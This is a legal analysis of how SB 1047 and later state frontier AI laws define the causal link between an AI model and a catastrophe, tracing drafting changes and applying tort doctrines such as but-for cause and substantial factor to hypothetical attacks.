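# The causal link between an AI model and a catastrophe in frontier AI bills: "caused or materially enabled" and its successors

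## Frontier AI bills and the causal link in their definitions of harm

A frontier AI bill is a proposed law that places duties on the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models. It aims to prevent rare and very large disasters, such as an attack with an engineered virus or a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one since 2025, after an earlier California bill failed in 2024. Such disasters usually need a human culprit outside the company that trained the model. A bill therefore has to define the causal link, which is how closely the model (or its developer's conduct) must be connected to a harm for that harm to count.

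Legislators have chosen which companies to regulate mainly by how much computing power they use. Under the California Legislature's failed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a "covered model" was one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing. Someone who fine-tuned another company's covered model (trained it further on new data) counted as a developer only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Operators of very large computing clusters had to check who their biggest customers were. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to the bill, nobody else had obligations, except that contractors could not retaliate against whistleblowers. The bill's rules for developers did not apply to a hospital or start-up that built a product on someone else's model.

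### From SB 1047 to the Illinois law

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 dates from 7 February 2024, according to the AGORA database entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The Assembly passed the final version on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might prove as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system ran in a high-risk setting. He did not object to the causal link. Because the bill never took effect, no court has interpreted it, and any account of what its phrases would have required is an interpretation of the text.

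Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, exactly a year after the veto, as the California Governor's Office announced in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The new law kept the 10^26 threshold, now counting later fine-tuning towards it, and reserved the heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the duties before training, the shutdown requirement and the annual audits among the provisions dropped, and notes that SB 53 does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The remaining duties are mostly to publish a safety framework and to report.

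New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and an amendment followed on 27 March 2026, according to the National Law Review. The amendment brought the law close to California's. It adopted the same revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their previous level, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Enforcement of RAISE begins in January 2027. Illinois became the third state to enact such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It is the first state to require annual independent audits, though most of the law's duties, including the audits, start on 1 January 2028.

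### Why the definition needs a causal link

A car's brakes can fail and hurt the driver without anyone deciding anything, but someone who wants to use an AI model to make a weapon has to ask it for help, obtain materials, build the weapon and release it, and can give up or fail at each step. If a bill counted every mass-casualty attack in which the attacker had used a model at some point, it would include an attack by someone who had only asked a chatbot to translate a train timetable. If it counted only harms that a model inflicted by itself, it would exclude deliberate misuse, which is what most worries the people who write these bills. The legislature has to draw a line between these extremes, and it does so in the wording of the causal link.

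Tort law, the body of civil law on compensation for injury, already applies to AI developers. As an article in Lawfare points out, they owe a general duty of reasonable care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, and may have to pay damages if they breach it and someone gets hurt. But tort law mostly operates after the event. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School, defends negligence as the best of the available tort doctrines for AI developers and still concludes that regulation in advance is urgently needed. SB 1047 was an attempt at such regulation. Its duties applied before anything had gone wrong, so the causal link had to describe harms that had not happened.

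### SB 1047's duties in order

Before starting to train a covered model, a developer had to put cybersecurity protections in place, be able to shut the model down, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to specify protections, identify a testing procedure, explain how the tests accounted for later modifications of the model, and state when the developer would carry out a full shutdown. Senior staff had to ensure that the company followed the protocol. The developer had to publish a redacted copy, and the state's Attorney General could demand the full one.

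A further set of duties applied before release, and also before any use beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, so a company's own commercial use of an unreleased model would have triggered them. The developer had to assess the model's capacity for harm and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them. It had to take reasonable care to install appropriate safeguards. It also had to take reasonable care that people could later trace the model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, back to the model. ("Critical harm" was the bill's term for the disasters it covered: mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, mass casualties or $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or from a model's own near-criminal conduct, and harms of comparable gravity.)

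Then came the ban. A developer could not use or release the model at all if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable.

"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law, the care a sensible person would take in the same position. SB 1047 listed four considerations for judging it, none of them conclusive: the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks.

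The causal link recurs at every stage, in slightly different words.

| Stage | Provision | Wording of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Aim of the protocol | avoid a model that poses "an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling" critical harm |
| Before training | Testing procedure | evaluate whether the model poses "an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling" critical harm |
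| Before release | Assessment | decide whether the model is "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling" critical harm |
| Before release | Safeguards | take reasonable care to prevent the model "from causing or materially enabling" critical harm |
| At release | Ban | no release if there is an unreasonable risk that the model "will cause or materially enable" critical harm |
| After a violation | Civil penalty | a violation "that causes" death, injury, property damage or theft, or that is an imminent threat |

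The testing provision lacks the word "materially". This looks like a leftover from drafting, since the summary of the June 2024 version in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) has "causing or enabling" in the corresponding places. The omission probably would have mattered little, because the final text's definition of critical harm included only harms that a model had "caused or materially enabled", so the stricter standard would still have applied.

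A developer can test in a laboratory whether a model is "capable of" contributing to a disaster, because capability is a property of the model. Whether the model "will" contribute to one also depends on who gets access, what the safeguards block and whether anyone tries. On this reading, a developer could have lawfully released a model it had found capable of critical harm, provided that the safeguards reduced the remaining risk to a reasonable level. The committee's June summary of the ban used the words "can cause or enable", which would have made that argument harder to make.

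### A forecast before release and a finding after an event

The duties in SB 1047 called for a forecast of whether a model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and how likely it was to do so. After an attack, a court or an investigator would need to determine whether the model had caused or materially enabled the harm. The same phrase covers both questions, but they need different evidence.

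A forecast concerns everyone who might use the model. It rests on tests, comparisons with what people can do without the model, and guesses about how many people would want to do harm. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of mass casualties might well be unreasonable, but SB 1047 didn't specify the probability at which a risk becomes unreasonable. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines an unreasonable risk as one that a reasonable person would not find reasonable. This is orthodox law, but it doesn't help an engineer interpret a test result.

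A finding that a model caused harm concerns one event, and often one attacker, who may be dead or silent. The evidence would be chat logs, seized notebooks, the attacker's training and any other materials he had. California's civil courts require the plaintiff to show that causation is more likely than not. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), one of the state's standard jury instructions, collects decisions holding that the judge must direct a verdict for the defendant if the probabilities are evenly balanced. So a developer could have broken the ban by releasing a model with a small but unreasonable risk and never face a finding that the model harmed anyone. And an attack carried out with the model's help would not by itself have shown that the risk had looked unreasonable on the day of release.

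The duty to make harms traceable belongs to this second inquiry. Without records that connect an output to a model, nobody could establish afterwards which model an attacker had used. SB 1047 also required developers to judge events as they unfolded, because they had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General about certain incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including unauthorised use of the model to cause or materially enable such harm.

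### The link between the violation and the harm

Besides the link between a model and a disaster in its definition of critical harm, SB 1047 required a causal link between a developer's violation and an injury in its penalty clause. The Attorney General could seek the bill's large fines only for a violation that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that amounted to an imminent risk or threat to public safety. For a first violation, the fine was capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for any later one at 30 percent. For a model right at the $100 million threshold, those caps would be $10 million and $30 million.

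Suppose a developer fails to publish its protocol, and an attacker then uses the model to disable a hospital network at enormous cost. The model may have materially enabled a critical harm, but the failure to publish almost certainly did not cause it, so the fine would be unavailable unless the omission was an imminent threat. Now suppose the developer neglects its security, and a thief copies the model and uses it in a crime that injures one person. The injury falls far short of a critical harm, but the negligent security might have "caused" it, in which case the fine would be available. The penalty clause therefore covered much smaller harms than the definition did, but it required a link to the developer's specific violation and had no counterpart to "materially enable".

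The final text attached no such condition to injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something. In the June version, according to the committee, injunctions too were available only in response to harm or an imminent threat. Under the final text, the Attorney General could apparently have sought an injunction over a bad forecast alone.

As commentators describe them, the penalty provisions of the later laws have no equivalent. According to Morrison Foerster, RAISE penalizes developers for failing to publish or report, making false statements, or breaching their own frameworks. Under such a law, the causal link matters mainly because it determines which risks a developer must assess and disclose.

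### What tort law means by a cause

If a court had had to decide whether a violation "causes" a death when a criminal does the killing, it would probably have started from tort law, which has established terms for this problem.

A *but-for cause* is one without which the harm would not have happened. If a tenant leaves a bath tap running and the ceiling below collapses, leaving the tap on is a but-for cause because the ceiling would otherwise have held. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicts that judges would often have applied this test to the developer's conduct by considering whether a malicious actor could "have just caused the harm anyway".

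Under California's general test of causation, a *substantial factor* is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and it must be more than remote or trivial. This test usually gives the same answer as the but-for test, because conduct is normally not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. The two tests differ when independent causes are each sufficient to produce the harm. If two neighbours' bonfires spread and together burn down a shed that either fire would have destroyed, the but-for test would excuse both neighbours, so the courts drop it in such cases. The same problem would arise if an attacker got the same complete instructions from two companies' models. The threshold is lower than the word "substantial" suggests, since under the decisions that the Judicial Council of California cites, even a very minor force is a substantial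 factor if it does cause harm. New York's legislature wrote the term into RAISE as first passed, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes.

*Foreseeability* concerns what a sensible person would have expected. If a pub leaves its cellar hatch open on a dark pavement, it is foreseeable that a passer-by will fall in, but not that a burglar will climb through and tunnel into the jeweller's next door, at least without some earlier warning.

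An *intervening actor* is a person whose act comes between the defendant's conduct and the harm. For example, a parking attendant leaves a customer's car unlocked with the key in it, and a thief drives it into a cyclist. The attendant's carelessness was a but-for cause of the crash, but the thief chose to steal the car and drove it badly. The attendant's liability depends largely on whether he should have expected a theft. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a defendant escapes responsibility for someone else's later crime by proving that he did not know, and could not reasonably have foreseen, that another person would be likely to exploit the situation in that way.

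The decisions quoted with that instruction differ. One holds that criminal conduct will ordinarily displace earlier negligence as the legal cause of an injury. Others treat this old rule as less rigid than it once was, and they rely on a principle from the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law. Under that principle, a defendant can still be liable for an injury caused by someone else's misconduct if the likelihood of that misconduct is what made the defendant negligent. This closely fits the position of a frontier AI developer, because the reason for requiring safeguards against weapons misuse is that somebody may attempt it.

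SB 1047 would have made it even harder for a developer to convince a jury that misuse was unforeseeable, because the developer would already have written a protocol against misuse, tested for it and filed a signed annual statement on the critical harms its model might enable. Ordinary tort law gives a company a reason not to look too closely for risks, since what it finds could weaken this defence, whereas SB 1047 would have required it to look. Ramakrishnan counts the incentive not to look among the worst features of relying on liability alone, because society depends on developers to discover these risks.

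## The first SB 1047 test: harm "significantly more difficult" to cause without the model

The phrase "caused or materially enabled" entered SB 1047 only in August 2024, the month of the final votes. Until June, the bill linked models to disasters by explicitly comparing what people could do with a covered model to what they could do without one. This comparison was part of the definition of "hazardous capability". The 8 April print of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) defines the term as a covered model's capability to enable one of the listed harms, where that harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the 20 March version has the same wording.

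The listed harms were an early form of the mass-casualty and $500 million harms in the final bill. This version already used the term "critical harm", but it meant only an event on this list, and the causal link was in the definition of the capability.

Suppose an extremist with two years of college biology wants to grow a dangerous pathogen. With textbooks, a search engine and smaller AI models, he would almost certainly fail. A covered model has a hazardous capability if it would make his task much easier. Answering his questions fluently isn't enough if he would get just as far with library books.

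### The positive safety determination

Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which required it to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The developer had to allow for a reasonable safety margin and for changes people might make to the model after training. It then had to certify its reasons, under penalty of perjury, to the Frontier Model Division, a state office the bill would have created.

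A developer that made the determination was exempt from most of the bill, but it still had to publish uniform prices for access to its model and report certain safety incidents. A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, but it took on duties much like those in the final bill and also had to follow official guidance. It could not begin training if there remained an unreasonable risk that someone would use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm.

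The 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. A developer could skip the analysis and accept the full duties.

A developer could claim the exemption before or after training. After training, it could test the finished model. Before training, it could rely on benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. The planned model qualified if it would score lower than a reference model on all the relevant benchmarks and be no more capable in general. The reference could be a model below the bill's threshold that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or another model that already had the exemption.

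The shortcut relied on benchmarks of general performance, but a model can be mediocre at general tasks and very good at virology if its developer trains it on enough virology. A second company could also base its exemption on a rival's, and a third could base its exemption on the second's, without anyone running a new test for dangerous capabilities.

The bill voided an exemption if the developer had overlooked a reasonably foreseeable risk, or a foreseeable weakness in its tests, and had wrongly concluded as a result that its model qualified. A risk counted as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or a body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had identified it by the time of release. The text did not require the other developer to have published its finding, so on a literal reading a company could have lost its exemption over a risk that a competitor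 had found and kept secret. The bill excused an honest mistake if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied with the full duties.

### What a developer had to show

The developer first needed a baseline of what people could already do without a covered model. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The baseline at the time therefore included books, websites, hired experts and probably every AI model on sale.

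The test required comparing how difficult the harm was to cause with and without the covered model. This meant choosing a task and the sort of person who attempts it, then measuring the difference.

Finally, an exemption required a margin, because a model that came close to the threshold did not qualify either. Having to account for later changes made the test much more demanding. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it. The bill's definition of post-training modification also included giving the model new tools or data and removing its safeguards. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests could therefore hardly support an exemption, since the developer had to assume that someone might remove it. For models without an exemption, the developer's protocols could rely on safeguards to prevent critical harms.

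Suppose a developer tests one hard laboratory step and finds that 10 percent of novices complete it without a covered model. It decides that doubling the success rate would be significant, which puts the threshold at 20 percent, and it leaves a margin, so a model fails if more than 15 percent of novices succeed with it. If 12 percent succeed in the trial, but the trial was so small that the true rate could easily be 18 percent, the developer can't reasonably exclude the possibility that the rate is above 15 percent. The bill set neither threshold, so the developer would have had to choose both, with whatever help official guidance and industry practice could give.

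### "Significantly", and more difficult for whom

The bill did not define "significantly". The legislators presumably meant "considerably", not the statistical sense, in which a significant difference is one that chance alone would rarely produce and can be tiny if the trial is large enough. That still leaves open whether difficulty means time, money, skill, the odds of success or the odds of getting caught. A model that cuts a trained chemist's project from ten months to eight has made it somewhat easier. A model that raises a novice's chance of success from zero to 1 percent leaves the task very difficult, but it may have created a threat where there was none.

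The text also did not specify who would be trying to cause the harm. A model that explains standard techniques would give little help to a government weapons laboratory but might help a student a great deal. Because the definition concerned what someone could use the model to do, it was safer for a developer to assume that the comparison had to hold for every plausible attacker, including the one the model would help most, which would make the exemption hard to get.

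The grammar is also ambiguous, because the text attached "significantly more difficult" to a "way" of enabling a harm, not clearly to the harm itself. If someone plans an attack by chatting with a covered model, the attack is hard to carry out in that way without the model, even if a manual would have served him equally well. On that reading, the test would exclude almost nothing, so a court would surely have compared the difficulty of causing the harm by any means.

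The wording fits least well when the model causes the harm on its own. If a model autonomously commits crimes that cost $500 million, there may be no user for it to "enable". The test would then have to be whether a smaller model could have done similar damage.

### "Without access to a covered model"

Suppose company A has released a covered model that gives real help with making nerve agents, and company B is about to release one that gives the same help. An attacker without B's model can use A's. Does B's model have a hazardous capability?

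Suppose company A releases a covered model and company B then releases an equally dangerous one. On the likelier reading of the test, A's release does not excuse B. The text referred to access to "a covered model", not "the covered model", which suggests a baseline with no covered models. If "a covered model" instead meant the particular model under assessment, A's model would be part of B's baseline, B's model would add almost nothing, and B could claim the exemption. That reading has a perverse result, since two companies releasing equally dangerous models at the same time could each cite the other's model to claim the exemption.

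The 5 June version of the bill supports the more likely reading, because in it the California Legislature changed which covered models the baseline excluded. The comparison was now with having no access to a covered model "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption", so people in the baseline could use exempt covered models as well as everything else. This made sense as computing got cheaper. Under the April wording, a developer in 2030 might have had to compare its model with a world that lacked even the harmless covered models in everyday use.

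Taken literally, though, the new wording was circular. Whether a model had a hazardous capability depended on which models were exempt, and whether a model was exempt depended on whether it had a hazardous capability. If we assume that a new model is exempt, it belongs to the baseline, so nobody needs any other model to do what it does. It therefore has no hazardous capability, which confirms the exemption. If we assume instead that it is not exempt, that assumption is confirmed in the same way. A judge would presumably have avoided the circularity by comparing each new model only with models that already had exemptions.

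Another change made on 5 June moved the baseline less visibly. Until then, "covered model" had also included any model that could match one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, however little computing power went into it. Legislators dropped that clause and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, critics had worried that the old clause would eventually catch smaller models, while supporters of regulation thought the narrower scope watered the bill down. Under the new definition, a cheap model with the same abilities as an expensive one was no longer covered, so it joined the baseline. Once somebody had released a cheap model that was good at designing nerve agents, an expensive one with the same skill would no longer have made the harm significantly easier to cause.

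### From "significantly more difficult" to "materially enabled"

Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times between March and August 2024. The table shows the versions that changed the causal wording or the standard of confidence that went with it.

| Version (2024) | Link between model and harm | How sure the developer had to be |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Harm "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model" | "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability |
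| 5 June | Same test, with exempt covered models now in the baseline | "reasonable assurance" that the model has none |
| 18 June, committee amendments | "causing or enabling" a critical harm | "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk |
| 15 August, author's amendments | "caused or materially enabled" | "reasonable care" |

The Senate passed the bill on 21 May with the original comparison intact. In June the sponsors were mostly concerned with the level of assurance the bill required from developers. Opponents claimed that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model could lead to catastrophe, which a group of Caltech researchers called virtually impossible. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* agrees that such a guarantee would be virtually impossible, but lists the claim that the bill required one among the four most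 significant falsehoods about it. The other three concerned perjury, the shutdown requirement and which developers the bill covered; none concerned the causal test. The 5 June text replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "reasonable assurance" and added that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

Brookings is right that the bill never required proof. But a developer seeking the exemption had to rule out a capability that might emerge only when skilled outsiders used techniques that did not yet exist, on a model the developer might not yet have trained. The word "reasonably" made this easier, but it was still hard.

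The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption at its hearing on 18 June, along with the concept of hazardous capability. Every developer of a covered model now had the full duties. The committee counted this among the changes that would "clarify and strengthen" the bill. It argued that the duties were not onerous, since they applied only to models costing over $100 million and resembled what the companies already claimed to do. It called basic risk assessment "the bare minimum that Californians should expect".

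This change removed the circular baseline and meant that developers no longer had to predict the capabilities of an untrained model to find out which duties applied. However, developers of expensive but plainly harmless models could no longer claim an exemption.

The new causal wording was looser. The protocol had to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of "causing or enabling" a critical harm. "Enabling" may imply a weak comparison with what someone could do without the model, because it is odd to speak of enabling someone to do what he could already do. But people also use the word for any sort of help, and a model that polished an attacker's emails ordering equipment could be said to have helped him. According to the committee's analysis, Senator Wiener committed to refining the bill's terminology further.

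Industry pressed for a tighter link. On 23 July Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only with substantial amendments. It objected to enforcing "reasonable assurance" before any harm had occurred, in a field where best practice was still a matter of original research. It proposed instead to hold a developer partly liable after a catastrophe if the developer's safety protocol had fallen short of best practice in a way that "materially contributed" to the disaster, even where a downstream actor had helped to cause it. Anthropic argued that a laptop's maker has no realistic way to stop a terrorist from using it, whereas AI developers can train a model not to assist in destruction and so have a duty to investigate such uses.

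Anthropic used "materially" to describe the link between a flaw in the protocol and the catastrophe. Three weeks later, the bill was amended to use the word for the link between the model and the catastrophe. Nathan Calvin, then senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* without mentioning Anthropic. His example was a bad actor who turns a safe model into a dangerous one but "could have just as easily" built a dangerous model from scratch. He wrote that ordinary tort law would not regard the original developer as having caused or materially enabled the harm, and that the amendment made clear that the bill did not depart from tort law on this point.

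The concessions of 15 August changed much more than the causal phrase. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* highlighted the removal of the proposed state agency and of certification under penalty of perjury, and the move from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". According to SC Media's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics*, some critics still opposed the bill because they expected it to stifle start-ups and open-source projects.

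### Where the comparison went

For some weeks in the summer, the bill did not explicitly compare having a covered model with not having one, unless "enabling" is read to imply that comparison. By the end of August, much of the comparison had returned, in two places.

Legislators probably added the exclusion for public information between June and August, since the committee's June summary doesn't mention one and Calvin describes an earlier version that the August amendments narrowed. The enrolled text, the version sent to the governor, excludes harms from information an ordinary person could reasonably get "from sources other than a covered model". This wording clearly descends from "without access to a covered model", and it leaves rival covered models out of the baseline, as the spring text probably did.

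The other is the word "materially", if Calvin's account of it is right. His test is whether the attacker could have carried out the attack just as easily without the developer's model, which is the April comparison in less formal language.

The amended bill no longer measured difficulty or required developers to show, with a safety margin, that a capability was absent. The public-information exclusion was also narrower than the old baseline, since it applied only to information. If a model wrote and ran the code for an attack on a water utility, its main contribution would be labour, and a developer who argued that the attacker could have hired a competent programmer would have to rely on the word "materially" alone.

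Rival models also became a harder problem. Calvin's example involves an attacker who could build a dangerous model from scratch, which few could afford. A more realistic attacker would download someone else's. If company A's covered model is already available and gives the same help as company B's, the public-information exclusion doesn't help B, because A's model doesn't count as another source. But on Calvin's account of "materially enabled", B could argue that the attacker would have done just as well with A's model. The spring wording, on its likelier reading, would not have allowed that argument.

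## "Caused or materially enabled": how much help from a model counts

The final text of SB 1047 did not define "materially enabled", although most of a developer's duties depended on the phrase. A company preparing to comply would have had to work out how much help from a model counted. It could have looked to the structure of the definition that contained the phrase, the sponsors' explanations, and older cases about people who help others do harm.

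### The definition of critical harm, clause by clause

Under the California Legislature's final text, an event was a critical harm if it was on the list of disasters and a covered model, or a copy or modified version of one, had "caused or materially enabled" it. The two verbs seem to cover different situations. A model that runs an attack by itself causes the harm, while a model that helps a person build a weapon enables it. Under an old rule, a criminal's free choice breaks the causal link to someone else's earlier carelessness. That rule could hardly have applied here with full force, because "enabled" would then have covered no attack by a human being.

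Parts of the list had their own causal wording. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, any material help with making or using the weapon could count. For cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the model had to conduct the attack or provide "precise instructions" for it. A model that only advised a hacker on which water company had the weakest defences would probably have fallen short, however useful the advice. The list ended with a catch-all for other grave harms of comparable severity, but a court would probably have hesitated to use it to get round a limit the legislature had just set.

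The item on autonomous models covered conduct that would be a serious crime if a human did it, including "the solicitation or aiding and abetting of such a crime". The drafters used the criminal law's term for helping here, but not for the general causal link. Aiding and abetting requires a guilty state of mind as well as help, while "materially enabled" seems to concern only the help.

The definition then listed exclusions. One concerned publicly accessible information. Another concerned models combined with other software, and applied if the model did not "materially contribute" to the other software's ability to do harm. Courts usually presume that a legislature means different things by different words in the same definition, so enabling presumably required more than contributing.

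The last exclusion removed any harm that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model had not caused or materially enabled. Because a model can't help anyone unless a developer has created it, the exclusion matters mainly when somebody else has altered the model. In Calvin's example of a safe model that a bad actor makes dangerous, the altered copy clearly enabled the attack, but the original developer may not have. The word "storage" keeps a developer within the definition when a thief copies the model from badly protected servers.

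None of the four nouns implies fault. *Guide to SB 1047*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, says that harms counted only if the developer "and their failure to take reasonable care" caused or materially enabled them. That describes tort law better than it describes this definition. The Judicial Council of California explains that "conduct" in the state's standard instruction on causation means the blameworthy act or omission. Suppose a developer carelessly leaves out a filter for weapons questions, and an attacker disguises his questions so well that the filter would have missed them. In tort, the missing filter did not cause the attack. Under SB 1047's definition, the release of the model could still have materially enabled the attack, making it a critical harm.

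### One attacker and three kinds of help

Suppose a trained chemist wants to release a poison gas in a crowded railway station. He has the knowledge and most of the equipment. Working alone, he would have been ready in October and would have spent $60,000, which he could afford. Consider three ways in which a covered model might help him:

- It answers his questions quickly, and he attacks in June.
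- It saves him $40,000 in wasted materials, and he attacks in October.
- It corrects some of his mistakes, which raises his chance of success from 50 percent to 80 percent, and he succeeds.

A court could have read "materially enabled" to require a but-for cause, a substantial factor, or only help that was more than trivial. The table gives the probable result under each reading and includes two further cases in which a second model would have helped him equally well.

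| What happened | But-for cause | Substantial factor, as California defines it | More-than-trivial help |
|---|---|---|---|
| He attacked in June, not October | Depends on whether the two attacks are "the same harm" | Same difficulty | Counts |
| He saved $40,000 that he could have spared | Does not count | Does not count | Arguable |
| His chance rose from 50 to 80 percent | Not proved | Not proved | Counts |
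| He got full instructions from two models and used both | Neither model counts | Both count | Both count |
| He used one model, and another would have done as well | Does not count, read literally | Unsettled | Counts |

### But-for cause

The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which the bill's sponsors wrote, leans towards the but-for reading, but only in its prediction about the exclusion for the developer's conduct. It doesn't define "materially enabled". It also words the test in two ways that can give different answers, as whether the attacker "could" have caused the harm anyway and as whether he "would" not have done so without the developer's activities. Suppose the chemist could have worked everything out in a library but would have given up. The model then enabled the attack under the "would" test but not under the "could" test. Tort law uses "would", and a court would probably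 have done the same.

The chemist who saves money is the easy case. He had the $60,000 and would have spent it, so without the model the attack would have happened on the same day in the same place. The answer would change if the savings had kept him from running out of money halfway through.

The June attack is harder because the answer depends on how a court describes the harm. The people on the platform in June would have survived if the chemist had needed until October, and other people would have died instead. Tort law compensates particular people, so for the June victims the model is a but-for cause. SB 1047, however, defined critical harm as a type of event, and a mass-casualty attack with a chemical weapon would have happened either way. The sponsors' wording, "caused the harm anyway", fits the bill's definition better. But I would be surprised if a judge had accepted that two hundred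 deaths did not count because other people would have died later. The four months also matter because the police might have caught him in that time, so a faster attacker is usually more likely to succeed.

The model raised his chance of success from 50 to 80 percent. If a hundred chemists like him used the model, 80 would succeed, and 50 of those would have succeeded without it. The model therefore made the difference for 30 of the 80 successful attackers, or 37.5 percent. Nobody can tell whether he is one of the 30. A California plaintiff has to show that causation is more likely than not, so the but-for case fails, although the model made the attack much more likely.

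The model might also make a disaster larger without making it possible. *Soule v. GM* (1994), one of the cases in the Judicial Council of California's notes, concerned a driver who broke her ankles in a crash and blamed a defect in the car. The California Supreme Court held that the carmaker was entitled to have the jury told that the defect was not a cause if the crash would have inflicted identical injuries anyway. If a hacker could have done $300 million of damage to a power grid alone, and a model's precise instructions raised the total to $600 million, the harm would not be identical, so the model would have caused some of it. Whether the model enabled a critical harm depends on whether a court counts only the $300 million it added, which is under the bill's $500 million threshold, or considers that the total would not have reached the threshold without it.

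### Substantial factor

In California, the substantial-factor test usually gives the same results, because an optional last sentence in the standard jury instruction adds the but-for test. Judges leave this sentence out in some cases, and the jury then considers only whether the conduct made a more than trivial contribution. Without the sentence, the June attack plainly counts, and the attack whose chance of success rose to 80 percent very likely does too, so the result for the chemist may depend on whether the judge includes it.

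In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court warned against overemphasizing the word "substantial". Defendants whose conduct was clearly a but-for cause had been arguing that their contribution was too small to be substantial, and the court considered this a misuse of the test. Suppose the chemist has everything except one missing detail, and the model supplies it in a two-minute conversation. Under *Rutherford*, that help is a substantial factor because the attack would have failed without it, even though it is tiny compared with his year of work.

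The thezvi guide would define "materially enable" as a significant contribution that is "robust and counterfactually important to the outcome". The missing detail is certainly counterfactually important, but it is less clear that a two-minute conversation is a robust contribution. If "materially" referred to the amount of help, a developer could argue that its model had given very little, but the developer would lose if the word referred to the difference the help made. The rest of the bill favours the second meaning. It also refers to "materially misleading" statements and to a protocol that a developer has "materially modified". Lawyers ordinarily take "materially" in such phrases to mean important enough to matter, so even a short lie can be materially misleading.

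### More than trivial help

On the loosest reading, "materially" excludes only trivial help, such as translating a timetable. The June attack counts because four months is a lot of time, and the $40,000 might count too.

Calvin's test gives this reading some support. It excuses a developer whose model "didn't help" an attacker who could have managed "just as easily" without it, and the chemist who needed until October without the model could not have done it just as easily. The sponsors' two explanations therefore lead to different results when the attacker would have succeeded anyway. The summary excuses the developer because the attacker could have caused the harm without the model, but Calvin's test apparently does not, because the model made it easier.

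The loose reading is too broad because people now use chatbots for all kinds of everyday tasks. An attacker might spend a year using a model to write emails to suppliers, fix his spreadsheets and plan his week. No single task matters, but together they could save him a month. If this counts, a model will have materially enabled nearly every future attack by a regular user of AI, and the phrase will no longer separate dangerous models from ordinary ones. It is also odd to say that help with a spreadsheet enabled a gas attack. The most natural meaning is between the but-for test and the loose reading. The model's help must have made a real difference to whether the disaster happened or how bad it was, but the plaintiff need not prove that the attacker would otherwise have failed.

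### Two models that would each have been enough

Suppose the chemist knows much less, and two companies' models each give him complete instructions. He reads both sets and follows the steps they share. Neither model is a but-for cause, so a court would drop that test, as it would for the two neighbours' bonfires. A Massachusetts jury instruction, *Motor Vehicle Negligence* (2024), explains why: a defendant whose negligence was capable of causing the harm by itself should not escape liability because another sufficient cause was operating at the same time. In *Major v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco* (2017), a California appeal court also applied the exception where there are more than two causes and some of them together would be enough. If three models each supply half of what the chemist needs, so that any two would be enough, none of the three developers could rely on the but-for test.

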